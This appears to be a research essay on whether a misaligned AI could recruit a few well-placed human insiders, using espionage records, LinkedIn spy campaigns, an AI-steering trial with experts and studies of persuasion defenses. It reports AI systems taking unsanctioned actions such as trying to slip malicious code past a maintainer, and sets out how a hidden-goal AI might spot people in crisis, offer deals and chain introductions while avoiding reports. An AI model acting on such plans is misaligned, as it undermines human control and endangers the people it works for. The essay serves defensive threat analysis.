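Tadepalli sees the midterm chatbots as one of several signs that AI persuasion works in experiments but not in real life. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

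He finds the same pattern in foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used the models to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, but doubts they changed anyone's mind.

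His explanation is that experiments remove the hardest part of persuasion. Volunteers agree to a long conversation and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas voters and social media users can ignore it. He also suspects that volunteers do not hold their views very strongly. Kalla's field experiment on hidden persuasion fits this explanation well.

The election results are weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a polling error of four points could easily hide a gain of half a point. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement also cannot answer a viewer's objections. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI advertising moved voters many points toward the Republicans.

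They are much less informative about recruiting a few people. Tadepalli introduces his subject partly as a threat to human control, in which an AI persuades people to act for it, but he limits his evidence to politics and social media, where a handful of converts would not be noticeable. An operation with almost no audience scores near the bottom of the scale even if one of its few readers has agreed to commit arson.

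Nearly everyone in Israel either never heard from Iran's recruiters or turned them down, but the campaign still recruited dozens of people. The authorities learned of them through criminal investigations. Election results and engagement figures could not have revealed them.

Published accounts of the Iranian cases describe handlers who offered money, and the recruits seem to have needed little convincing. The cases are therefore not evidence of AI persuasion, but an AI that could pay people might not need special persuasive skill either.

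Tadepalli's point about attention does apply to recruitment. An AI that had to contact strangers would find, as the campaigns did, that about 98 in 100 never reply. It could make up for this by contacting more people, but this would lead to more reports. An AI that already ran a popular chatbot would avoid the problem. But Kalla's experiment suggests that having someone's attention is not enough to change their mind. Nobody has run a similar experiment in which the chatbot offers its users money for a small favor.

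## Are people with useful access as persuadable as the rest?

Iran's recruiters in Israel took whoever replied, but a plan that depends on an insider needs someone who is both highly susceptible and well placed. Such a person is harder to find, and this is the strongest objection to the argument about recruits. Organizations choose whom they trust with important systems, and if they choose well, nearly all highly susceptible people will lack access to those systems.

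### How many people are both?

A hypothetical population of one million contains 10,000 well-placed people and 1,000 people who would agree to a particular serious request. If access and susceptibility are independent, 1 in 1,000 of the well-placed people would agree, so the AI has 10 potential recruits among them. If vetting and training make well-placed people a tenth as likely to agree as the average person, the AI has 1. If well-placed people use and trust AI more than average, and this makes them three times as likely to agree, the AI has 30. Each cell of the table gives the numbers for these three cases in that order.

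| | Would agree | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 10 / 1 / 30 | 9,990 / 9,999 / 9,970 |
| Not well placed | 990 / 999 / 970 | 989,010 / 989,001 / 989,030 |

Suppose these are expected numbers and the plan needs three insiders. The chance that enough of them exist is 99.7 percent if the traits are independent, but only 8 percent if vetting works as well as assumed. With 1,000 well-placed people instead of 10,000, the expected numbers fall to 1, 0.1 and 3, and the chances that at least one insider would agree are 63, 10 and 95 percent, respectively. The relationship between access and susceptibility therefore matters most for small, specialized workforces, such as the staff of one AI company.

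### Americans who spied

The US Defense Department set up a research center called PERSEREC in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the center's database to describe 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy in those years. Courts convicted most of them, while others defected, died or received immunity first.

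| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |

Having divided loyalties means putting another country or a cause before the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment, usually about treatment at work, and ingratiation is the wish to please someone. Coercion, including blackmail, was the main motive for five people in the first group and for nobody after that. Researchers inferred these motives from published accounts, sometimes from what the spies said after their arrest, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

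Money was at least part of the motive for 37 of the 67 people in the most recent group, but two-thirds of the group were never paid. Across all three periods, the authorities intercepted half of the unpaid spies before they could pass anything on. Another quarter of them were serving a cause or another country and did not ask for money.

These numbers are tiny compared with the number of people who could have spied. About 56 percent of the most recent group, or 38 people, held a security clearance when they began. If 4 million Americans held clearances throughout those 26 years, an assumption made only to show the scale, about 1 in 2.7 million of them began spying each year and were later discovered. At that rate, a company with 2,000 insiders would expect one such spy about every 1,400 years.

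That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that vetted people resist recruitment. Herbig has no doubt that other spies remain undiscovered. More importantly, nobody knows how many of the 4 million ever received an offer, so the figure doesn't show how often offers succeed. A foreign intelligence service has too few officers to hold a friendly conversation with every cleared employee, but an AI that those employees used at work could do so.

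Of the 207 people whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered. They needed no persuading, but they had to know whom to approach, and the most common first step was to contact a foreign embassy. A misaligned AI hiding its aims would attract few volunteers, since nobody would know it wanted help. It would have to notice an employee's willingness in ordinary conversation and raise the subject itself, which again creates the risk that the employee reports it.

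Half of the recent spies were 40 or older when they began spying, and of the 40 spies whose education is known, 60 percent had at least 16 years of schooling. This suggests that an organization could not protect itself just by hiring mature, well-educated people. It doesn't show that educated people are easier to recruit, because jobs with access tend to require education.

### Susceptibility changes

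Vetting examines a person at one moment, but people's circumstances change. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented the terms of his early retirement in 1989, took classified documents with him, and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access to classified work in 2011, retired, and sold technical data for $5,000. In both cases the buyer was an undercover FBI agent. Both men had held clearances, and a security officer who interviewed them a few years earlier might have found nothing to worry about.

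Herbig discusses personal crises like these as triggers for espionage. A crisis alone is not enough, because many people lose a job or a marriage without betraying anyone. Herbig also lists necessary conditions: opportunity, the idea of spying, a motive, a weak conscience and weak outside controls. A crisis may supply the motive when the others are already in place.

An AI that could wait would benefit from these changes. Suppose that at any given moment 1 in 1,000 insiders is in a crisis that would make them agree, and that such a crisis lasts six months. A company with 2,000 insiders then has two potential recruits on an average day. Over five years, about 20 different people would have such a crisis. A chatbot that employees confided in every day would be well positioned to notice when one began.

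The AI also runs a risk because someone who agrees during a bad month may recover, regret it and confess. But known spies often lasted long enough to do damage. In the most recent group, 72 percent passed information before the authorities stopped them, though only 18 percent kept spying for five years or more.

### Approaches on LinkedIn

A recruiter can also start with people who have access and then look for the susceptible ones among them. LinkedIn makes the first step easy because its users publish their job titles. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals there in five years, according to the BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. City AM later reported, in *MI5 warned Whitehall China uses LinkedIn to spy on MPs*, that suspected Chinese operatives had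 approached more than 20,000 people in the UK, often through LinkedIn. Years before the MI5 warning, German security officials had found that fake profiles had contacted at least 10,000 Germans, as Meyer (2017) reports in *LinkedIn Is China's Newest Espionage Tool, German Spies Warn*.

MI5 warned that Chinese nationals had used LinkedIn profiles for "outreach at scale" to UK lawmakers, including Members of Parliament (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*).

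These totals count approaches, and MI5's figures do not show how many people handed anything over. The conversion rate would be 1 in 10,000 if two out of 20,000 people did, and 1 in 100 if 200 did. In *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, the campaigner Luke de Pulford says that China sends tens of thousands of messages and that the effort is worthwhile "if one or two come back". His remark explains why a very low rate would not discourage the recruiters, but he isn't estimating the rate.

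Court cases would not settle the question either, because a count of convictions can miss recruits the authorities know about. City AM reports that British prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China because the government would not confirm that China was a threat to national security.

There is better evidence about the first step, accepting a stranger's request to connect. The University of Portsmouth surveyed 1,000 UK professionals in April 2022 and estimated from their answers that 16.8 million LinkedIn users may have accepted contacts they did not know. About 1.6 million of these users worked in sensitive industries. These people have both access and some openness to strangers, as in the top left cell of the table, but they agreed only to add a contact. To learn whether people in sensitive industries are warier, we would also need to know how many of them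 refused.

### Insiders and AI

The best-known insider to take an AI's side was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, after months of testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, he concluded that it was sentient. He said it had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had done so. He also published conversations with it, and Google put him on leave and then fired him. Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that, as far as the company knew, nobody else had drawn such conclusions.

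One person in several hundred would be a far higher rate than 1 in 100,000. But it rests on a single case, which became famous because it was unusual, and Google's count would miss any colleagues who quietly agreed with Lemoine. There is no sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan. Lemoine also went public with his claims and lost his access, so he would have been little help to an AI that needed a discreet insider. Still, his example shows that knowing a system technically and testing it for a living don't make a person immune to being persuaded by it.

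In its tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, including the failed attempt in July 2026 to get malicious code past a software maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, none is known to have caused real harm, but in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

A randomized trial by Anthropic, published in October 2026, offers firmer evidence about professionals at work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyze data with an AI agent's help. The specialists had to estimate the benefit of an advice program for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For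 each choice, a coin flip that the specialists did not know about determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An option's share rose by about 72 percentage points when the agent favored it instead of its rival. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration would hardly matter for an effect this large.

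The agent also argued for one of the two final recommendations, again chosen by a coin flip. This had an effect of only 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the options it had favored in the technical choices had a strong indirect influence. In an exploratory analysis, those options correctly predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. An AI might sway a decision more by shaping the analysis behind it than by arguing for the decision itself.

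Afterward, 77 percent of the participants repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence because her "mind is active". The trial suggests that this kind of confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has been influenced. It also suggests that the report rate could be very low for subtle influence, because people can't report what they haven't noticed.

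IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. But with 50 people, the trial could detect only large differences, and it had no non-experts for comparison. The participants also had good reason to follow the agent. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, versus 6 percent of those done with it.

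Nobody in the trial had to break a rule or take a risk, and both options were always defensible. The results are good evidence that an AI could get most experts to help it unknowingly when a decision is a close call, without searching for susceptible ones. They provide little evidence about whether the same experts would knowingly leak a file.

The link between having access and trusting AI could also grow stronger over time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that officials who distrust very capable AIs will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust them. If that happened, competition would gradually move trusting people into jobs with access, even if nobody became more trusting. The post mentions a January 2026 announcement by the US Defense Secretary that leading AI models would soon run on every network in his department.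 The announcement is evidence that officials will be exposed to AI, but not that they are susceptible to it, since an official can rely on an AI for summaries and still refuse to give it a password.

### Helpers who need little persuasion

An AI could avoid having to change minds by finding people who already share its goals. Some people believe that AI systems deserve freedom or legal rights, and a few of them work at AI companies. The nearest parallel is the growth of divided loyalties among American spies. More than a third of the recent group acted mainly for a country or cause they already cared about. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI also mostly moved existing supporters to sign.

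But sympathy alone doesn't make someone a recruit. Moon had at least 100 American admirers for every American member of his church. Suppose 1 in 100 employees at a company of 2,000 strongly favors freedom for AI, and 1 in 100 of these sympathizers would break the law for it. The company would then have 20 sympathizers and about an 18 percent chance of employing at least one willing insider. That is a serious risk for a single company, but the AI would have to identify the right person among the 20, and the others might be horrified by the request. Many people who support rights for AI would also want the AI to obtain them lawfully.

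The other route is to offer people something they want. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. If the action also benefits the persuader, no deception is necessary. On this view, an AI could become very persuasive just by being very good at finding such deals, even if it had no charm.

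Two people may have only a few useful deals to make with each other. Binder's solution is a persuader who acts like a market maker, a trader who profits by buying from sellers and selling to buyers. The persuader learns what many people want and what they can offer, arranges exchanges among them, and keeps part of the benefit as influence. Each new participant makes more exchanges possible.

Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate, as told by the biographer Robert Caro. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had seats they did not particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. He got senators the seats they badly wanted, and they knew that future favors depended on him. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him anyway.

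Recruiting through deals changes the objection about access. Vetting looks for weaknesses such as debt or resentment, but Johnson's senators were powerful people with ordinary ambitions, and their power made them worth dealing with. Useful access could likewise make a person more likely to receive a good offer from an AI and no less likely to accept it. People who have profited from a lawful deal also have little reason to report it. Binder adds that a person who refuses a deal bears the whole loss and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting, so each deal can be sensible even though together they make the AI dangerously powerful.

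Binder thinks competition might limit any one AI's influence, because rival AIs might make better offers. But a small lead could also grow, because the AI that finds the best deals gains money and information it can use to find more.

Honest deals also become expensive when the request is a crime, a limit Binder doesn't discuss. Suppose an engineer values her career and freedom at $3 million and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them. If she is purely self-interested, she would want more than $300,000. The AI would have to get that money unnoticed, and she could not go to court if it failed to pay. Iran's Israeli recruits mostly worked for far less, probably because many misjudged the risk or did not know whom they were helping. People who work so cheaply for these reasons are highly susceptible and have not struck a good bargain. Binder's argument is strongest for lawful favors, such as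 hiring someone, approving a purchase or supporting a policy, which could still help an AI gain power.

### From a poorly placed recruit to a better one

Even if highly susceptible people rarely have access, they may know someone who does. Herbig's figures give this idea some support. Among the 87 recruited American spies, friends had recruited 22 and family members eight, about a third in total. In the most recent group, 44 percent had no current security clearance when they began, and some of them relied on accomplices. But a friend who recruits a spy may already be an insider, as John Walker was when he began spying, so the figures don't show how often outsiders gained access through someone they knew.

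The case of Tai Shen Kuo shows that someone with no access to secrets can get them through others. Kuo owned a furniture import business in New Orleans. While expanding his business in China, he met a man who worked for the Chinese government. The man asked him to gather information from friends with government jobs. In the late 1990s Kuo got to know James Fondren at a country club. Fondren had just retired from the Air Force and was struggling to start a consulting firm, and he began writing papers for Kuo's contact for pay. In 2001 Fondren returned to government as a senior official with a Top Secret clearance, and some of his later papers contained classified material. In 2006 Kuo met a second source, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, at a party. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan.

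Fondren was not yet well placed when Kuo first paid him. Access can change, as susceptibility can, so a patient recruiter can cultivate people before they have anything to give. Kuo also had an advantage over a stranger online, because both men knew him as a friend. MI5 worries about a weaker version of this effect on LinkedIn. The BBC reports that once one employee accepts a fake profile, colleagues become more willing to accept it too.

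The same connections later exposed the whole group. FBI agents investigating a different spy found Kuo's name in the spy's address book. They followed Kuo to Bergersen and to the courier who carried his documents. They arrested Kuo at Fondren's house, which led them to investigate Fondren. All four went to prison. But the operation had run for about a decade, and an AI with a shorter plan might have finished before the arrests.

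Persuadable people without useful access could help the AI recruit contacts who have it, but contacts who refuse may report the request. For a rough calculation, suppose vetting works, so that only one well-placed person in the population of a million would agree directly, along with 999 people who are not well placed. Suppose also that the AI recruits all 999, that one in ten of them has a close friend or relative who is well placed, and that 1 in 50 of those contacts agrees to help. The AI gains two more insiders on average, raising its total from one to three, but about 98 contacts refuse. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting the request, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody does. If the report rate is 10 percent, that chance falls to about 1 in 30,000.

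The true report rate might be higher or lower than these values. People may hesitate to report a friend or a brother, but a strange request is also easier to notice when it comes from someone they know well. Indirect recruitment therefore weakens the objection about access without removing it. It works best for an AI that needs only one introduction, from a recruit whom the right person already trusts, as Fondren trusted Kuo. If an AI had to try hundreds of introductions, someone would probably raise the alarm before it reached an insider.

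## Do defenses meant for everyone protect the most persuadable?

The last premise of the argument about recruits is that common defenses mainly lower the average person's susceptibility and may leave the most persuadable people exposed. The best test would measure how persuadable people are, give a random half of them the defense, and compare its effect on the most and least persuadable. Trials of defenses against AI persuasion have only recently begun, and they mostly compare averages. Employers have tested defenses against phishing emails for much longer and have records of who fails repeatedly.

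### A warning before the conversation

People tend to resist persuasion more when they know that someone is attempting it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning based on this idea in two trials with Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information, can be instructed to persuade, and may present one side of an issue. In the first trial, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's view unless that view was close to neutral.

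Without the warning, attitudes moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48 percent (margin of error 37 to 60 percent). In the second trial, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

This is a large effect for one paragraph of text. Orchinik and Rand also found no sign that the effect varied across topics or styles of argument, though it could still vary across people. Participants saw the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after, so the trials show how well a warning works soon after people read it.

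Even if the warning halved the conversion rate for everyone, including the most susceptible people, it might not stop an AI that needs only a few recruits. In the earlier example of a million people, the expected number of recruits would fall from 10 to 5, and an AI that needed three would still have an 88 percent chance of getting them.

Warnings can also come during the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 120 people in which a second AI privately alerted users to manipulation. The alerts cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 65.4 to 30.4 percent.

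### Labels that identify an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The hope is that knowing this will make people more careful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label disclosing this on 1,500 UK adults in the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers chose because an earlier experiment had found people fairly persuadable on them.

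Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. Almost everyone who saw the label (97.8 percent) remembered it. But it added little information, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI.

A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including orders to change their opinion and not to admit doing so. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that this protection depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. But initial support is a poor measure of susceptibility, because a firm opponent and a persuadable one can begin with the same score.

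Disclosing a chatbot's instructions would also be a hard defense to use against a misaligned AI. A campaign knows what it has told its chatbot to do, but a developer may not know that its model has acquired a goal of its own. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested avoids this problem because it can be given without knowing the AI's goal.

Labels on written messages do little better. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy. They told some that an AI expert had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI did not change this result, but older people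 responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels make people think content is less accurate but have few wider effects.

Labels reach nearly everyone, so low uptake is not the problem. But they hardly protect even the average person, so they are a poor fit for the premise that general defenses protect most people but not the most persuadable.

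### Teaching people how persuasion works

A longer lesson might help people who would ignore a label. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose answers that a scoring system rates highly. They also see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and tailor a message to its reader.

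In the trial, 274 Americans either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain options. The chatbots succeeded with 59.4 percent of the people who had watched the video and 48.2 percent of those who had played the game. They succeeded less often with players in all three scenarios, but the difference in each one was too small to rule out chance. Participants also knew they would not lose real money.

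The game raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no less likely to give in. People who often negotiated, sold things or promoted ideas at work were more likely to give in. Knowledge of AI and practice at persuasion may therefore be poor predictors of who will resist.

The trial was too small to reveal much about the most persuadable players. Of the 42 who met the chatbot that asked for money for no stated cause, 11 still agreed to pay. Take-up is also a concern, because 156 of the 469 people who began the study left early or failed the first attention check, even though the researchers were paying participants. An unpaid public course would probably lose a larger share. Fan and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasts.

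Prebunking is a related method that shows people weakened examples of manipulation before they meet the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces it to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. In a recent field experiment, researchers ran 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices as YouTube ads, reaching about 5.4 million users. Ads reach people who would never sign up for a course. But the average benefit was small: viewers became about 5 percent better at recognizing the techniques. Recognizing a technique in a quiz is also easier than resisting it in a conversation with a trusted chatbot.

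There is some evidence that prebunking helps the people most inclined to believe false claims. In 2019 Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who also worked on the YouTube videos, tested a game in which players produce fake news. About 15,000 players rated headlines before and after playing, and those who first found the false headlines most believable improved the most.

But the study had no control group, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of the extra improvement. People who do unusually badly on a first test tend to do better on a second one even without a lesson, because their first result was partly due to bad luck.

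### Phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link, on the theory that people learn best just after making a mistake. Clicking a link is a small, careless act, so these exercises resemble recruiting people without their knowledge more than persuading them to betray an employer. But they record how the same people respond to repeated tests, which trials of AI persuasion seldom do.

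*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health. For eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one fake phishing email a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, only an error page.

Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8 percent of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8 percent clicking on one about vacation policy. The hospital's required annual security course did not seem to help, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

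Most people who clicked took little notice of the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. People who had finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email than those who had received one but not finished it. This may be because the lesson worked or because more careful people were more likely to finish it.

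*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favorable to training. It followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 organizations and reported that sustained exercises and targeted training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. Such a fall is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails, because less tempting emails would also lower the rate. Ho and colleagues discuss an earlier controlled trial with about 14,000 corporate employees in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one. The usual training therefore probably helps little on average, though a better program might do more.

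### Repeat clickers and bad luck

If a small group of employees causes many of the failures in phishing exercises, the average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk. Canham, Posey and colleagues (2021) looked for such a group in *Phishing for Long Tails*. In *Security Awareness Training*, Canham summarizes an analysis of 6,000 employees in which about 6 percent caused about 29 percent of the failures. These "repeat clickers" had failed at least four exercises in 18 months and fell for about half of the emails.

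According to Canham, an attacker who targeted three members of this group would be virtually certain to succeed. If each has an even chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one clicks is 87.5 percent. But the researchers defined the group by its past failures, so it will include some people who were merely unlucky, and its future click rate may be lower.

Luck matters because even a modest risk adds up. If a person has the same chance p of clicking on each email, the chance that they click at least once in n emails is

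1 − (1 − p)^n

If a person has an independent 12 percent chance of clicking on each email, the chance that they have clicked at least once is 64 percent after eight emails and 92 percent after twenty. In the San Diego trial, 9.7 percent of employees clicked in the first month, and 56 percent had clicked at least once by the eighth month. Most of those people were not repeat clickers.

The table compares the San Diego results with a model in which everyone has the same 12 percent chance of clicking on each of eight emails. The model produces about as many clicks in total as the trial recorded.

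| Number of clicks in eight months | Employees in the trial | Employees in the equal-chance model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 56% | 64% |
| At least 2 | 25.9% | 25% |
| At least 3 | 9.8% | 6% |
| At least 4 | 3.5% | 1% |

Two clicks are weak evidence that someone is unusually susceptible, since chance alone would produce about as many people with two or more clicks as the trial found. Four clicks are better evidence, because they were about three and a half times as common as expected by chance. The chance estimates are rough, partly because some employees joined or left during the trial and received fewer emails. But the pattern suggests that a small group is more likely to click, and that many others lapse occasionally.

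In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of earlier clicks. They studied 19,341 university employees over 17 exercises. After clicking on one email, people clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent after not clicking.

People who click once may click again because they have always been careless, or because the first click and the lesson that followed changed them. Before adjusting for lasting differences or past behavior, the researchers estimated that a click raised the chance of another by 11.6 percentage points. After adjusting, they estimated an increase of between 1.4 and 7.1 points, depending on the method. If the lowest estimate is right, lasting differences between people account for 85 to 90 percent of the apparent effect of an earlier click. If the highest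 is right, more than half of that effect remains, so the size of the stable group is quite uncertain.

If susceptibility depends partly on the message or the day, a recruiter who tries again will find people whom the last round missed. If the same few people were always the susceptible ones, a second round would find almost nobody new. Hundreds of San Diego employees avoided seven phishing emails and clicked on the eighth, so training given only to people who click would not have reached them before they clicked.

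### How a good average can leave the tail exposed

The most susceptible people may skip the defense. Suppose a course made everyone who finished it impossible to recruit, but people finished it only as often as the San Diego employees finished their lessons. If an AI had ten potential recruits in a pool of a million, an average of 7.6 would remain, and the AI would have a 98 percent chance of finding three. A trial that included only people who completed the course would still show perfect protection.

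Only employees who had just made a mistake saw the San Diego lessons, so the completion rate describes only them. It does not show whether those who clicked most often were also the most likely to skip the lessons. But employees who had seen a lesson before completed 24 percent of later ones, compared with 23 percent for people seeing their first, so repeat clickers as a group do not seem to have been especially unwilling to complete them.

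Susceptible people may also respond less to the training they do take. Ho and colleagues cite a study of employees who had to take an intensive course after failing at least five exercises in two years. In the next five exercises, these employees still clicked more often than their coworkers. The course did not make them as safe as everyone else, but they may have improved a great deal from a worse starting point.

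The San Diego result for static-page lessons is more worrying. Each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with an 18.5 percent increase in the odds of clicking later. Employees had to click repeatedly to see several lessons, so the increase may reflect that they were already more prone to click. But interactive lessons showed no such increase, which makes it harder to explain the result by differences between people alone. Hydari and colleagues also found that employees who engaged with the lesson were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people.

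Finally, the effect of training or a warning may fade before an AI approaches the person. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their earlier level within four or five months, and in one study within a month. An AI that can wait could approach people later. The trials of warnings and disclosures against AI persuasion measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so they did not test how quickly the effects fade. A chatbot can repeat its warning every time, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to it.

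### Do the most susceptible gain the most?

A defense for everyone should plausibly help the most susceptible people most, because they have the most room to improve. Someone who never clicks on phishing emails cannot improve at all. In the San Diego trial, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent. If it did so equally for everyone, it would cut a 10 percent chance of clicking to 9.1 percent and a 50 percent chance to 47.5 percent, a drop almost three times as large.

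Even with a defense in place, a highly persuadable person is very likely to click. An attacker who targeted three such people would have an 86 percent chance of fooling at least one, down from 87.5 percent without the defense. The most persuadable people can therefore benefit more from a defense than anyone else and remain almost as useful to the attacker, because their usefulness depends on how much risk is left.

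Hydari and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence about people who have already failed a phishing exercise. After a basic lesson, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6 percentage points. The increase almost disappeared when the lesson discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious messages. However, the comparison rests on only 17 exercises, and most of the people who had clicked once were not repeat clickers.

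The prebunking game also seemed to help susceptible people more, though this may reflect regression to the mean. The data therefore give some support to the idea that susceptible people can gain more than others, but not to the hope that a general defense will reduce their susceptibility to a safe level. The employees who kept clicking after an intensive course are evidence against that hope. The question is still open for AI persuasion, because the trials have not compared a defense's effect on people who were easy to persuade beforehand with its effect on people who were hard to persuade.

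### What AI companies and regulators measure

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They could use these tests to look for rare, extreme effects, but they usually report persuasion results as an average success rate. The chatbot that asked for money without a cause in the LLMimic trial came from an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to get another AI to hand over money. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57 percent. When Fan and colleagues tried the scenario on people who had not played the game, 11 out of 34 (32 percent) agreed to pay.

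So the test may overstate how often people give in, though 34 people is a small sample and the AI models may have differed. Even if the averages matched, the test would be a poor guide to the most persuadable people, because copies of one simulated victim probably vary much less than people do.

The companies' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model's abilities reach set thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion and reserved its highest level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that could do this to only one person in a thousand would fall far short of that level, yet it could find a thousand recruits among a million people. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks and said it would handle the risk through other rules, such as its limits on political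 campaigning.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A few recruits might cause harm on that scale, but "systematically" fits a broad effect better than a handful of successes. Anthropic's 2025 policies had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for manipulation.

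The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing the recruitment of a few people. It lists harmful manipulation among four major risks that companies must assess, and includes attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. That would cover a model that could win over a few well-placed people. But the code lets each company define its own levels of acceptable risk and does not require them to report results for the most susceptible people, so a company could still assess manipulation with a trial that reports only the average.

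## Should defenses single out the most persuadable people?

If a defense meant for everyone leaves the most persuadable people likely to give in, the obvious remedy is to find those people and protect them further. Public health involves a similar choice between treating the people most at risk and lowering everyone's risk. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared the two approaches in 1985, and much but not all of his argument applies to recruitment.

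### Treating a few people or changing everyone
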